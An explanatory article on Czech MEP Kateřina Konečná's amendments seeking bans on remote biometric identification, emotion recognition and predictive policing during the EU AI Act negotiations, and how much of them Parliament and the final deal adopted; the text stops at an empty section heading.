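# Kateřina Konečná's demands for bans on biometric surveillance in the EU AI Act negotiations

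## Who was Konečná in the AI Act negotiations, and what was being negotiated?

Kateřina Konečná is a Czech Member of the European Parliament (MEP). Between 2021 and 2023 she represented The Left, then Parliament's smallest political group, in negotiations on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which regulates the sale and use of AI systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the act in April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Some of its most contested provisions covered police use of AI to identify people in a crowd by their faces, judge emotions, or estimate who will commit a crime. In June 2022 Konečná tabled amendments to prohibit such uses.

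### Career and changes of group

Konečná won a seat in the lower house of the Czech parliament in 2002 and joined the Communist Party of Bohemia and Moravia (KSČM) in 2005. She has sat in the European Parliament since July 2014. She led KSČM from October 2021 to May 2026, which included almost all of the AI Act negotiations.

Konečná belonged to The Left throughout her part in negotiating the AI Act, and documents from those years describe her as a member of that group. After the European election of June 2024 she sat with the non-attached members, who belong to no group. On 21 October 2026 she announced a move to Patriots for Europe, a far-right group, according to Radio Prague International's *Parlement européen : la communiste tchèque Kateřina Konečná rejoint les Patriotes pour l’Europe* (2026). She said that sitting outside any group limited her in pursuing her programme, according to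 Novinky.cz's *Konečná přestupuje k Patriotům* (2026). Májek (2026), in *Babiš ve Sněmovně hájil vstup Konečné k Patriotům*, reported that the Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, whose party ANO belongs to the Patriots, defended the move a day later but added that the group still had to vote on it. Some party colleagues were outraged. On 4 November she gave up her KSČM membership after 21 years, according to Machová (2026), in *Europoslankyně Konečná po vstupu do Patriotů odchází z KSČM*.

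### What a shadow rapporteur can and cannot do

Parliament sends each bill to a committee, which names one member, the rapporteur, to draft its report and lead the negotiations. The other political groups each appoint a shadow rapporteur to follow the bill and negotiate for the group. The committees on Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) shared the lead on the AI Act. Their rapporteurs were the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei for IMCO and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache for LIBE.

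Any MEP can table amendments, but a shadow rapporteur also has a place in the meetings where rapporteurs and shadows merge hundreds of rival amendments into "compromise amendments", which usually go to the committee with a majority already behind them. A new prohibition can enter a bill this way. In March 2026, for instance, Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* described rapporteurs and shadows negotiating a later bill to simplify the AI Act. Their compromise text added to the original proposal a ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes.

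Shadow rapporteurs can also attend the trilogues, the closed talks in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a final text. The rapporteurs lead for Parliament and defend the position adopted in plenary, even if a shadow disagrees with it. A majority in committee, then a majority in plenary, and then the member states must accept the wording. Konečná, a shadow from the smallest group, therefore needed the votes of larger groups for every ban she wanted.

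Madiega (2021), in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for Parliament's research service, named Konečná as The Left's shadow rapporteur in November 2021, when IMCO alone was provisionally in charge of the bill. After LIBE joined, Madiega's updated entry listed two shadows for The Left, Konečná and the German MEP Cornelia Ernst, without matching either to a committee. Minutes of the European Parliament (2022) for a joint hearing on 21 March 2022 list Konečná among the speakers as "Kateřina Konečná (IMCO)", which shows that she was the shadow for IMCO. Ernst was presumably the shadow for LIBE, though this is an inference from those documents.

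The AI Act is one entry in Parltrack's *40 Shadow reports of Kateřina KONEČNÁ*, a list from a website that republishes Parliament's records. Most of the other entries concern health, medicines or transport. Her work on the Act was still extensive, and Parltrack's *368 Amendments of Kateřina KONEČNÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes proposals from the transport committee as well as from the two lead committees.

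### The four technologies

Biometric systems measure the body, most often the face, but also the voice or the way a person walks. The European Commission's *Umělá inteligence* (2023), a set of questions and answers in Czech, distinguishes two kinds of comparison. In a one-to-one comparison, the system checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate matches a traveller to a passport. In a one-to-many comparison, it searches a database for a match. Remote biometric identification (RBI) is one-to-many comparison at a distance, and the people in front of the camera need not take part or even know it is happening.

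Real-time RBI happens live or almost live. Cameras in a railway station might compare every passing face with a police watchlist and alert an officer while the person is still on the platform. The Commission's definition also covered short delays, so that police could not avoid the rules by briefly delaying the video.

Post RBI works on stored material. After a demonstration, investigators might compare faces in recorded street footage with a database to find out who attended. The matching is the same as in real-time RBI, so a ban on real-time use alone would not stop police from identifying the same people from the same cameras the next day. Real-time RBI lets police stop someone on the spot, while post RBI lets them reconstruct where someone has been, for as long as the recordings exist.

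According to the European Commission, the accuracy of biometric identification varies with the camera, the light and the distance, and with the person's ethnicity, age and sex. The Commission considers even a 0.1% error rate high when a system checks tens of thousands of people a day. If one in every thousand innocent passers-by set off a false match, a station with 50,000 passengers a day would produce about 50 wrong alerts daily.

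Emotion recognition is AI that infers feelings or intentions from the face, voice or other bodily data. One example is iBorderCtrl, a research project to build an "intelligent lie detection system" for travellers entering the EU. Patrick Breyer, then an MEP for the German Pirate Party, cited it as a target of criticism. The dispute concerns both privacy and whether the method works. In an amendment reproduced in Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2021/0106(COD)*, the Czech Pirate MEP Marcel Kolaja objected that such systems rely on a merely presumed link between emotions and facial expressions. If that link is unreliable, better cameras and more careful officers will not make the results accurate.

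Predictive policing uses AI to estimate who will offend or where crime will occur, based on profiles or past data. For example, a police force might use people's age, address and arrest record to score how likely they are to reoffend. Past arrests partly reflect where officers patrolled and whom they stopped, so a system trained on arrest data can direct more police attention to the same people. The digital rights organisation Access Now called these systems "inherently discriminatory" in *EU Parliament’s Draft Of AI Act*, its response to the first parliamentary draft in April 2022.

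### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The Commission sorted AI systems by risk. It proposed to ban a few practices in Article 5, allow "high-risk" systems under strict obligations, require only transparency from others, such as chatbots, and add no obligations for the rest. The dispute over biometric surveillance was largely about which uses belonged in Article 5 and which on the high-risk list.

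Of the four technologies, Article 5 covered only real-time RBI, and the ban applied only to its use by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. Madiega pointed out that facial recognition for other purposes, in marketplaces, public transport or even schools, could go ahead after a conformity assessment.

The Commission also attached three exceptions to the ban. Police could use real-time RBI:

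- to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify suspects in serious crimes, which the draft defined through the list of offences for the European arrest warrant and a maximum sentence of at least three years.

Before any of these could apply, a member state had to choose to allow them in its own law. A court or an independent administrative authority then had to expressly authorise each use. This authorisation requirement appears in the recital that another MEP sought to amend, as recorded in Parltrack's *Activities of Jörgen WARBORN related to 2021/0106(COD)*.

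Commission President Ursula von der Leyen defended this design when 40 MEPs asked for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. According to Patrick Breyer's *AI proposal*, she justified face surveillance by the need to look for missing children and criminal suspects. Breyer replied that the technology wrongly reports large numbers of innocent people. Biometric Update's *EU Parliament meeting shows facial recognition still at the center* reported in October 2022 that other critics feared the first exceptions would lead to more. Von der Leyen's examples are hard to dismiss, since minutes count when a child is missing. But to find one child by live facial recognition, the cameras have to be in place beforehand and scan everybody who walks past. Court authorisation limits how often police switch the system on, but does little about either of these points.

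The Commission put the rest on its high-risk list, which covered eight areas, including biometric identification, law enforcement and border control. Post RBI came under biometric identification. The law enforcement area included lie detectors and similar tools for detecting a person's emotional state, as well as systems that assess an individual's risk of offending or predict crimes by profiling people. Outside police work and border control, emotion recognition was generally subject only to a duty to inform the people exposed to it.

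Providers of high-risk systems had to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep the systems open to human oversight and register them in an EU database. According to Madiega, only biometric identification needed a prior assessment by an outside body, while providers of other high-risk systems not already subject to EU product rules could assess their own. A company selling crime prediction software to the police would therefore have certified its own product.

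Many MEPs already wanted more than this. In 2021 LIBE adopted a separate, non-binding report on AI in policing by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions. According to Breyer, who negotiated it for the Greens/EFA group, the report called for a ban on any police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. A majority in one of the two lead committees had backed a broad ban about a year before Konečná tabled her amendments, so she did not start the campaign for one.

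### The path of the bill

The bill took a little over three years from proposal to law, and Parliament spent the first months disputing which committees should handle it.

- 21 April 2021: the Commission presented its proposal. Parliament needed until 1 December to agree on the lead committees, according to Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022).
- 25 January 2022: IMCO and LIBE held their first joint debate, with Commission officials present. Konečná appears among the speakers in the minutes of the European Parliament (2022).
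- 20 April 2022: the two rapporteurs completed their text, Benifei and Tudorache (2022), in *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation*, which added a partial ban on predictive policing. Konečná's amendments followed in June.
- December 2022: the Council adopted its common position. It wanted to let police use biometric identification in public spaces in exceptional cases, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023) explains.
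- 27 April 2023: Parliament's political groups reached a common position after months of internal talks, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*. On 11 May the two committees approved the joint report by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions.
- 14 June 2023: the full Parliament adopted its negotiating mandate. The first trilogue was due that same evening, according to Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023).
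- December 2023: after further trilogues in the summer and autumn, the negotiators reached a political deal.
- 2024: Parliament adopted the law in March and the Council endorsed it in May, as the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* records. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 13 June, and it entered into force in August.

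## What did Konečná's amendments ask Parliament to ban?

The amendments that Konečná signed in June 2022 would have banned anyone from using remote biometric identification (RBI) in public places, whether live or after the fact. They would also have banned emotion recognition in almost every setting and police use of AI to predict crime. The Commission had proposed banning RBI only when police used it in real time, with three exceptions.

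Parltrack lists 368 amendments under Konečná's name. Of these, 27 date from the transport committee's work in May 2022, and none of those concerns biometrics. The other 341 went to the IMCO and LIBE committees on 13 June. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments to protect fundamental* put the total before the two committees at about 3,000, so she signed roughly one in nine.

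### Two overlapping sets

Konečná tabled her amendments to Article 5 with other MEPs from The Left. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023), which names the members behind each amendment, shows two overlapping sets from the group. Konečná is listed first on one set, and the Basque MEP Pernando Barrena Arza is listed first on the other. Cornelia Ernst and the Greek MEP Elena Kountoura signed most of the amendments in both sets. Parltrack credits an amendment to everyone who signed it.

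| Use to be banned | Konečná named first | Barrena Arza named first |
|---|---|---|
| RBI in publicly accessible spaces | none | 1238 |
| RBI in migration, border surveillance and humanitarian aid | none | 1320 |
| Emotion recognition in general | 1293, 1321 | 1337 |
| Lie detectors and emotion detection by public authorities | 1283 | 1294 |
| Crime prediction and individual risk scores | 1331, 1338 | 1285, 1302 |
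| Police profiling and crime analytics | none | 1310, 1314 |
| Sorting people by biometric traits | 1326, 1327 | 1339 |
| Face databases built by mass scraping | 1309 | 1333 |
| Police use of private face databases | 1312 | 1330 |

Barrena Arza was the first signatory of the general ban on remote biometric identification (RBI). Konečná also signed it, and as shadow rapporteur she was one of those who had to negotiate for it, but the list of signatories does not show that she drafted it.

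### Remote biometric identification

Amendment 1238 removed the word "real-time" from the Commission's ban, along with the restriction to law enforcement and the clause that introduced the exceptions. It would have prohibited the sale of remote biometric identification (RBI) systems that "are or may be used" in publicly accessible or online spaces, and the use of RBI in publicly accessible spaces. A supermarket could not have checked customers' faces against a list of shoplifters, and police could not have run recorded street footage through a database.

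The words "may be used" make the ban broad. Face-matching software sold for a private office building would also work in a railway station, so on a plain reading a company could not sell it at all. One-to-one checks, such as unlocking a phone, would have stayed legal.

The signatories also changed the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's articles but are not binding on their own. Amendment 452 added a sentence to the recital on live identification saying that such systems should be prohibited. Amendment 485 deleted the recital that required a court or independent authority to approve each use. Another recital classed both real-time and post RBI as high-risk, and Amendment 550 changed its conclusion to say that both "should be prohibited". This change is the clearest evidence that the signatories meant the ban to cover post RBI.

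Konečná signed the deletion of only one of the three exceptions, the one for finding suspects in serious crimes (1276 and 1278). Only Barrena Arza and Ernst signed the deletions of the other two, which covered missing people and imminent threats. But amendment 1238 removed the clause on which all three exceptions depended, so the lack of her signature does not show that she wanted to keep live facial recognition for missing children. Barrena Arza and Ernst also tabled each of their deletions twice, which suggests a mix-up over signatures more than a disagreement.

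### Why some amendments kept the authorisation rules

The four MEPs who signed the full ban also signed amendments 1374 and 1392, which kept the Commission's system for authorising live remote biometric identification and extended it to "online spaces". Amendments 453, 480 and 488 made matching changes in the recitals. On their face, the amendments asked for both a ban and a permit system.

Some of the confusion comes from Parltrack, which prints deleted and inserted words together without marking either. Amendments 469 and 479, for example, look identical to the Commission's text, so they presumably contain deletions that do not show. But this cannot explain the confusion over amendments 1374 and 1392, because the European Parliament's list labels deletions and does not label these two as deletions. Different signatories cannot explain it either.

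The phrase "or online" appears beside "publicly accessible" throughout the text, including in recitals about data protection (amendments 504 and 514). Someone seems to have inserted it wherever it fitted as a fallback, so that the rules would cover online spaces even if the ban failed. In that case, police would have needed permission for live identification online, which the Commission's version did not require. The voting list is consistent with this, since amendment 1374 would fall if Parliament deleted the authorisation rules.

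No document confirms that the four MEPs intended a fallback, and the drafting was untidy. The Left did not table deletions of the authorisation rules in paragraphs 3 and 4 of Article 5, although social democrats, Greens and liberals all did. If Parliament had adopted Amendment 1238 without those deletions, the act would have banned live identification but kept the rules for authorising it.

### Emotion recognition

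Konečná sought to ban emotion recognition everywhere, not only in policing. Amendment 1321, which listed her name first, proposed banning the sale and use of "emotion recognition systems" without exceptions. Barrena Arza's Amendment 1337 was identical.

She also headed Amendment 1293, a softer version that banned AI that infers emotions "except for health or research purposes or other exceptional purposes", and required regulatory review and "full and informed consent at all times". A hospital might have used the exception to keep a tool that reads distress from a patient's face. The amendment did not define "other exceptional purposes", so companies could have disputed what the phrase covered. The consent rule was stricter, particularly for the police, because a person under arrest can rarely refuse freely. Amendment 1293 was probably her second choice, since it allows some uses that 1321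 forbids.

Two further amendments, 1283 and 1294, would have prohibited public authorities from using AI as lie detectors or to detect a person's emotional state. They would have protected suspects and migrants even if Parliament rejected a general ban. Amendment 1283 went well beyond biometrics, banning AI for assessing students, screening job applicants, deciding on welfare benefits and, with an exemption for small providers, scoring credit. Most of these uses were on the Commission's high-risk list, so Konečná's demands on surveillance were part of a wider attempt to ban uses that the Commission had proposed to regulate.

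The scope of the proposed ban on emotion recognition depended on how the Act defined the term. The Commission defined it as inferring emotions or intentions. Amendment 1031 added thoughts and states of mind, with "deception", "trustworthiness" and "truthfulness" as examples. Without that addition, the maker of a lie detector could have argued that the ban did not apply because lying is not an emotion.

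### Crime prediction and other police uses

The Commission's recital on law enforcement named seven kinds of police AI as high-risk. Amendment 584 changed the recital's conclusion from regulation to prohibition and, as Parltrack prints it, applied this to the whole list:

- assessing an individual's risk of offending;
- lie detection and emotion detection;
- detecting deepfakes;
- evaluating the reliability of evidence;
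- predicting crime from profiles or past behaviour;
- profiling people during an investigation;
- crime analytics, which means searching large sets of data for hidden patterns.

The amendments to Article 5 were more selective. Barrena Arza's set added five of the seven to the list of prohibited practices and left out deepfake detection and the evaluation of evidence. Police have good reason to test whether a suspicious video is fake, so a ban on the software for doing so would have been hard to defend. The articles are probably the better guide to what the signatories wanted. The display may hide a deletion in Amendment 584. The amendment also exempted tax and customs authorities' administrative proceedings from the ban.

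Konečná led two amendments proposing broader bans on prediction. Amendment 1331 would have banned forecasts about individuals, groups or locations by police, criminal justice authorities or other public bodies working with them. Amendment 1338 would have prohibited police and criminal justice authorities from using AI "to make predictions, profiles or risk assessments for the purpose of predicting crime". This would have covered risk scores at bail hearings as well as software at police stations.

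The reference to locations closed an obvious loophole. Software can send patrols to a particular street without scoring any individual, so a ban on profiling people might not cover it, even though residents would still see more officers and face more stops.

Other amendments concerned the databases behind facial recognition. Amendment 1309 banned building them through "untargeted or generalised scraping" of social media profiles or camera footage, and 1312 barred police from using private databases. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of civil society groups, named Clearview AI, which sells face searches, as the kind of service these bans would affect in its post *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance*. Amendment 1312 was identical to one from the liberal MEPs Sophie in 't Veld, Michal Šimečka and Róża Thun. Members of different political groups evidently worked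 from shared text, so the wording of Konečná's amendments is not always her own.

### Drafting against loopholes

The proposed ban covered "remote" identification, which Amendment 457 defined by a system's capacity rather than the camera's distance. A system would count as remote if it could scan several people in its field of view, so that identification could happen without some of them knowing. This would hold even with warning signs or "pre-enrolment". A football club, for example, could not have escaped the ban by putting up a notice at the gate or by registering season-ticket holders' faces in advance.

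Amendment 1054 took the same approach to the definition of RBI. It changed the Commission's text from systems "for the purpose of" identifying people at a distance to systems "capable of" doing so. A supplier could then no longer avoid the rules by describing its product as a crowd counter if the product could also match faces. As with Amendment 1238, the drawback was breadth, since many general-purpose products have that capability.

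EU data protection law defines biometric data as data that allows or confirms the identification of a particular person. A system that reads nervousness from a voice may not need to identify the speaker, so its maker could claim that rules on biometrics don't apply. Amendments 367 and 1025 therefore used a wider term, "biometrics-based data", for physical or behavioural signals whether or not they identify anyone. Benifei and Tudorache had introduced the term in their draft report of April 2022, and Amendment 367 explained why emotion recognition and biometric categorisation needed it.

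The Commission had excluded online spaces from its description of publicly accessible spaces because they are not physical, and Amendment 384 added them. This could matter when a crowd streams its own demonstration, because police could run the faces in the stream through a database without installing a camera. Amendment 1238 covered online spaces in its ban on sale but mentioned only publicly accessible spaces in its ban on use, so it relied on Amendment 384 to extend the ban on use to online spaces.

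Police might also treat the act's narrow exceptions as permission. EU law already restricted how police processed biometric data, and amendment 503 stated that the new act neither weakened those protections nor gave police a legal basis for remote biometric identification. Amendment 1074 extended the definition of "law enforcement" to include the judiciary and the rest of the criminal justice system. Amendment 880 deleted an exemption for foreign authorities using AI under police cooperation agreements with the EU.

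### The reasons in the texts

Most of the reasons in these amendments came from the Commission. It wrote in its recital that live RBI could affect the private life of much of the population, "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from exercising their freedom of assembly. It also acknowledged that inaccurate systems can produce biased results, particularly by age, ethnicity, sex or disability, and that police use of AI involves a "significant degree of power imbalance". Konečná and her colleagues kept these sentences but changed the conclusions drawn from them.

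That was a sound tactic, because the Commission could hardly dispute its own description of the harm. But some of the reasons support a ban better than others. Bias is an argument against inaccurate systems, so it weakens as they improve. The argument about the feeling of constant surveillance gets stronger, because people have more reason to stay away from a protest when cameras recognise them more reliably.

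A ban on post RBI was harder to justify. The Commission's recital stressed that live identification has an immediate impact and leaves little time for checks or corrections, but investigators working on stored footage do have that time. The recital that 550 amended gave only bias as a reason for banning post RBI, which is weak support for such a large demand. Reclaim Your Face made the stronger argument that authorities could "turn back the clock" and identify journalists or people seeking reproductive healthcare long after the event. A ban would also have had a drawback that the amendments did not address, since police with a clear image of a robber from a shop camera would apparently have been unable to search for a match.

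In Amendment 584, Konečná's side cited the lack of any redress procedure and asked for systems to be designed from the start so that people could have wrong results corrected. In Amendment 340, it argued that autonomous decisions by machines conflict with human dignity and called for "the primacy of humans over machines".

### How her position compared

The joint draft by the rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, did not change the Commission's provision on remote biometric identification (RBI). The voting list contains no joint amendment from them to that ban, its exceptions or its authorisation rules. They had already proposed a partial ban on crime prediction, which The Left sought to widen, but the draft did not contain what The Left was asking for on RBI.

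In June the two rapporteurs tabled separate amendments with members of their own groups. According to Reclaim Your Face, Benifei backed a full ban, while Tudorache supported all of the campaign's demands except extending the ban to post RBI. Konečná was therefore on the same side as Benifei.

Konečná has little public record on the subject. Reclaim Your Face lists her as a supporter, alongside Patrick Breyer, Marcel Kolaja and the French Left MEP Anne-Sophie Pelletier. No speech, article or interview has been found, in Czech or English, in which she argued for these bans between 2021 and the plenary debate of June 2023. At an event on biometric mass surveillance with eight MEPs, Breyer read out a text by Ernst as The Left's contribution. The amendments are therefore the best evidence of what Konečná wanted, though they present her group's case more than her own.

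Most of Parliament looked likely to favour some kind of ban that summer, according to an analysis cited in Biometric Update's *European Parliament asks for proposed amendments to AI Act and gets thousands*. Reclaim Your Face counted 24 MEPs from five groups who had tabled amendments for a full ban on remote biometric identification (RBI), both real-time and post. Konečná was presumably one of them, since her amendment 1238 fits that description. Another 18 MEPs wanted to ban real-time use without exceptions, and one more wanted only to remove the exceptions.

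The campaign also claimed that 177 MEPs favoured a stronger ban, although only 43 had put forward such amendments. It counted 24 of these MEPs as representing 158 members, because some were rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs and some had tabled amendments for their whole group, and then added the other 19. A shadow rapporteur's signature does not guarantee the group's votes.

By the same count, few MEPs opposed a stronger ban. Three EPP members wanted RBI classed as high-risk instead of banned, and 14 MEPs accepted a ban but wanted it less restrictive. The 14 included both EPP shadow rapporteurs, who negotiated for Parliament's largest group. Even if all 177 had voted for a stronger ban, they would have made up only a quarter of the 704 members, and many of them had not asked for Konečná's ban on post RBI.

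## How much of this did Parliament adopt in June 2023?

Parliament adopted much of what Konečná had asked for. Its negotiating mandate of 14 June 2023 included a ban on live remote biometric identification (RBI) in public places, with no exceptions, and a ban on most AI that predicts who will commit a crime. But it allowed police to use RBI on stored footage with a judge's permission, and it banned emotion recognition in only four settings. Konečná voted against the text in committee. The day before the plenary vote, she said she could not support it unless Parliament also adopted amendments that she and Cornelia Ernst had tabled.

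### How the ban won a majority

The social democrats, the Greens and The Left held well under half of Parliament's seats, so they could not pass a ban on live remote biometric identification (RBI) by themselves. In September 2022 the liberal group, Renew Europe, began supporting a ban. Together the four groups had just over half of the seats, enough to pass it without the centre-right European People's Party (EPP).

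The EPP won a concession allowing investigators to use RBI after the event if a court authorised it, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*. Konečná's amendments would have banned this too.

On 11 May 2023, the IMCO and LIBE committees rejected an EPP amendment to allow exceptions for live remote biometric identification, then approved the whole text. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists 83 members in favour, one fewer than the press reported, with 7 against and 12 abstentions.

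Konečná was one of the seven who voted against, along with Ernst, Anne-Sophie Pelletier and the Spanish MEP Miguel Urbán Crespo. The other two members of The Left who took part abstained. Nobody from the group supported the text, although it contained the ban on live RBI that the group had sought. With 83 votes in favour, The Left could protest without putting that ban at risk.

The other three opponents came from the right. At least one of them, Swedish EPP member Arba Kokalari, wanted fewer restrictions on the police and later urged Parliament to let them use AI in real time to stop terrorist attacks and kidnappings.

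### The EPP's push for exceptions

MEPs had until 7 June to table amendments for the plenary, according to Agence Europe's *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification ahead of European Parliament vote*. The EPP tabled several that would have restored the Commission's exceptions allowing live remote biometric identification in cases involving missing people, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes.

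This surprised other groups, because the EPP had already obtained its concession on stored footage. Brando Benifei, one of the two rapporteurs, accused the EPP of breaking the committee agreement. The European Conservative reported that the EPP claimed it was still free to propose changes, while other groups denied any such arrangement. Andreas Schwab, a German EPP member, pointed out in plenary that his group had also asked for a separate vote in committee. The EPP had been open about its position, but it kept the concession while reopening the rest of the agreement.

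The European Parliament's *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga* (2023) is the full record of the plenary debate on 13 June. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, used the example of a missing child to argue for exceptions. He told Parliament that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours of disappearing. He argued that police should therefore have every available tool and that the Commission's proposal had been balanced. His French colleague Geoffroy Didier accused the left of putting ideology before safety.

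Lenaers's figure shows why speed matters, but also how little time police would have for a live search, because someone must first notice that the child is missing and give them a usable photograph. He gave no estimate of how many children live RBI would save.

Benifei replied that the committee text already let police act "when the worst happens". They could use RBI on recordings, with a judge's approval, to investigate a crime that had already taken place. This would help after a known abduction, though perhaps not in the first hours. It would not help prevent an attack or find a child who had wandered off when nobody suspected a crime. In those cases the ban had a real downside, and its supporters had to argue that it was still justified.

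Patrick Breyer, the German Pirate MEP, argued that use of the exceptions would become routine. Courts have thousands of people on wanted lists at any time, so police would always have a reason to keep the system running. This is a strong objection to the exception for suspects, which Didier described as covering offences punishable by at least three years in prison. It is weaker against the exceptions for imminent attacks and missing children, which would justify a search only for a limited time. Schwab mentioned only those two when he defended his group's proposal.

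Breyer also said that biometric mass surveillance had never found a terrorist and that up to 99% of its alerts were false, but he cited no study in his speech. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian social democrat, described a Pentagon test in which soldiers evaded an AI detector by somersaulting or hiding in cardboard boxes. His example proved little about facial recognition, because the system detected human figures and did not match faces.

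Several opponents compared live facial recognition with surveillance in China or Russia. Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish EPP member, objected that the comparison was a way to silence legitimate concerns about security. He said the EPP wanted specific exceptions under European rule of law. Marcel Kolaja, the Czech Pirate MEP, had made the same warning by asking members to imagine the worst politician in their own country with a "remote control" for such spying. Court approval protects people only as long as the courts remain independent, and the cameras would remain after a change of government.

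The exceptions had opponents on the right as well as among the left and the liberals. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the conservative ECR group, opposed both live and retrospective remote biometric identification in public places. He expected police to use it first to find terrorists and missing children, and then to look for other suspects. He agreed with Konečná on this point, but he had voted for the committee text and told Parliament that he supported the bill.

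### The Left's counterproposal

The European Conservative reported that The Left tabled a rival proposal for a total ban on biometric identification by authorities. The committee text already banned live remote biometric identification in public places, so there the proposal would mainly have removed the police exception for stored footage.

Konečná said in plenary that she and Ernst had tabled "a number of amendments" that put the protection of citizens first, so she was one of the two members behind the group's amendments and very probably signed this one. Its number is uncertain. A further ban would naturally have gone directly after the ban on live RBI, where HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists votes on adding new points through amendments 772, 773 and an identical pair, 776 and 790, but does not name who tabled them.

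The amendment failed, whichever number it had. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the plenary made no changes to the committees' version.

Konečná spoke for The Left in the debate, but did not mention biometrics. She argued that AI used to decide access to education, assess job applicants or dismiss staff should always count as high-risk, which the text did not guarantee. She also wanted to ban employers from using AI to monitor workers without their consent, and called such monitoring a "corporate dystopia". She said she could not support the proposal if Parliament rejected the amendments. She added no written statement to the record.

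Speaking for the group, Ernst asked for a complete ban on facial recognition, "not only in real time, but also afterwards". She said the group would not agree to rules that helped to perfect human rights violations at the EU's external borders.

In a short statement for the press that week, published in The Left in the European Parliament's *Strasbourg Focus* (2023), Konečná complained that "biometric surveillance or workplace monitoring" were still permitted. The text did still allow police to use remote biometric identification after the fact, and it allowed emotion recognition in many settings, but her statement did not mention that it banned live remote biometric identification. She also objected to parts of the bill unrelated to surveillance, so her vote in May did not reflect only her view of the biometric provisions.

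A separate amendment, *Amendment 1* (Breyer, Daly and colleagues, 2023), proposed banning AI that detects, monitors or analyses people's behaviour at a distance in public places. A ban on RBI would not cover, for example, a system that alerts police when someone loiters in a station but does not identify them.

Sixty-two MEPs from several groups signed the amendment. Ten belonged to The Left, including the group's co-president Manon Aubry and Elena Kountoura, who had signed many of the 2022 amendments alongside Konečná. Neither Konečná nor Ernst signed, although this does not show that they opposed it. The amendment failed, since the plenary left the committees' text unchanged.

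### The vote of 14 June

Parliament rejected the EPP's exceptions and kept the full ban on live RBI by 335 votes to 235 (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*). It also rejected, by 327 votes to 233, an EPP recital stating that the benefits of live RBI could outweigh its risks in extraordinary circumstances.

Parliament then approved the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Benifei said that a very large majority of the EPP had supported it, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. At least 164 of the members who voted for the text had not voted to keep the full ban on live RBI, so support for the ban was much narrower than the final result suggests.

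Press reports of the final vote gave totals but did not list how individual members voted. Konečná had made her support conditional on amendments that Parliament then rejected, so she presumably voted against or abstained. Her own condition does not show how the rest of The Left voted, and the group had been split between opposition and abstention in May.

### What Konečná got

The table compares the mandate with the amendments that Konečná signed in 2022.

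| Practice | What Parliament voted for | How much of her demand |
|---|---|---|
| Live RBI in public places | Ban on use by anyone, without exceptions | All of the ban on use, but no ban on sale |
| Post RBI in public places | Ban, except for police pursuing serious crime with a judge's authorisation | Part |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Part |
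| Crime prediction | Ban on systems based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour | Most |
| Sorting people by biometric traits | Ban where the traits are sensitive, such as ethnicity or religion | Part |
| Face databases built by mass scraping | Ban | All |
| Police use of private face databases | No separate ban | None |

The ban on live remote biometric identification (RBI) was Konečná's clearest success. Parliament removed all three of the Commission's exceptions and extended the ban beyond the police. It did not adopt the ban on sale that she had also sought. A sale ban would have been hard to combine with the exception for stored footage, because police would have needed to buy much the same software.

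Pingen (2023), in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, described the only exception to the ban on "post" remote biometric identification, which is done on recorded footage, as the prosecution of serious crimes after judicial authorisation. Police with that authorisation could have searched street footage for a murder suspect, but they could not have identified everyone at a peaceful demonstration when there was no serious crime to prosecute. A shop could not have searched its recordings for a known thief.

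This was much stricter than the high-risk status the Commission had proposed, but it avoided the main drawback of Konečná's total ban. However, under the exception cameras could still record everybody, and the protection would depend on how strictly judges examined each request.

Of her main demands, Parliament fell furthest short on emotion recognition. She had proposed banning it everywhere, but Parliament banned it only in four settings where people, such as suspects in police interviews or pupils in classrooms, can rarely refuse it. Shops and call centres could still have tried to read their customers' moods, although Kolaja's objection that the technology is unreliable applies just as much there. The ban also left out public bodies such as welfare offices, which one of her amendments would have covered.

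The Commission had only classed predictive policing as high-risk, but Parliament's mandate would have banned systems that assess the risk of someone offending or reoffending, and systems that predict offences by profiling people or assessing their traits or past crimes (European Parliament, 2024). The ban would have covered groups as well as individuals.

That article covered location only as a characteristic of a person. It would have banned software that scores someone partly on where they live, but arguably still allowed software that ranks streets by past burglaries without profiling anybody. Konečná's amendment was meant to close this loophole by banning forecasts about places as well.

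Parliament also voted to ban the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or camera footage to build databases, much as she had proposed. It did not adopt her separate proposal to ban police from using private face databases. The scraping ban would have covered a database built by copying photographs from social media, but not one built another way, such as from customers' own photographs.

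## What was left of the demands after the December 2023 deal?

The deal with the member states undid most of what Parliament had adopted on police surveillance. The final AI Act lets police use remote biometric identification live for three purposes, and on recorded footage when investigating any crime. It bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, and crime prediction only when it is based solely on a person's profile or personality traits. Konečná voted against the Act in March 2024.

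### What the member states wanted

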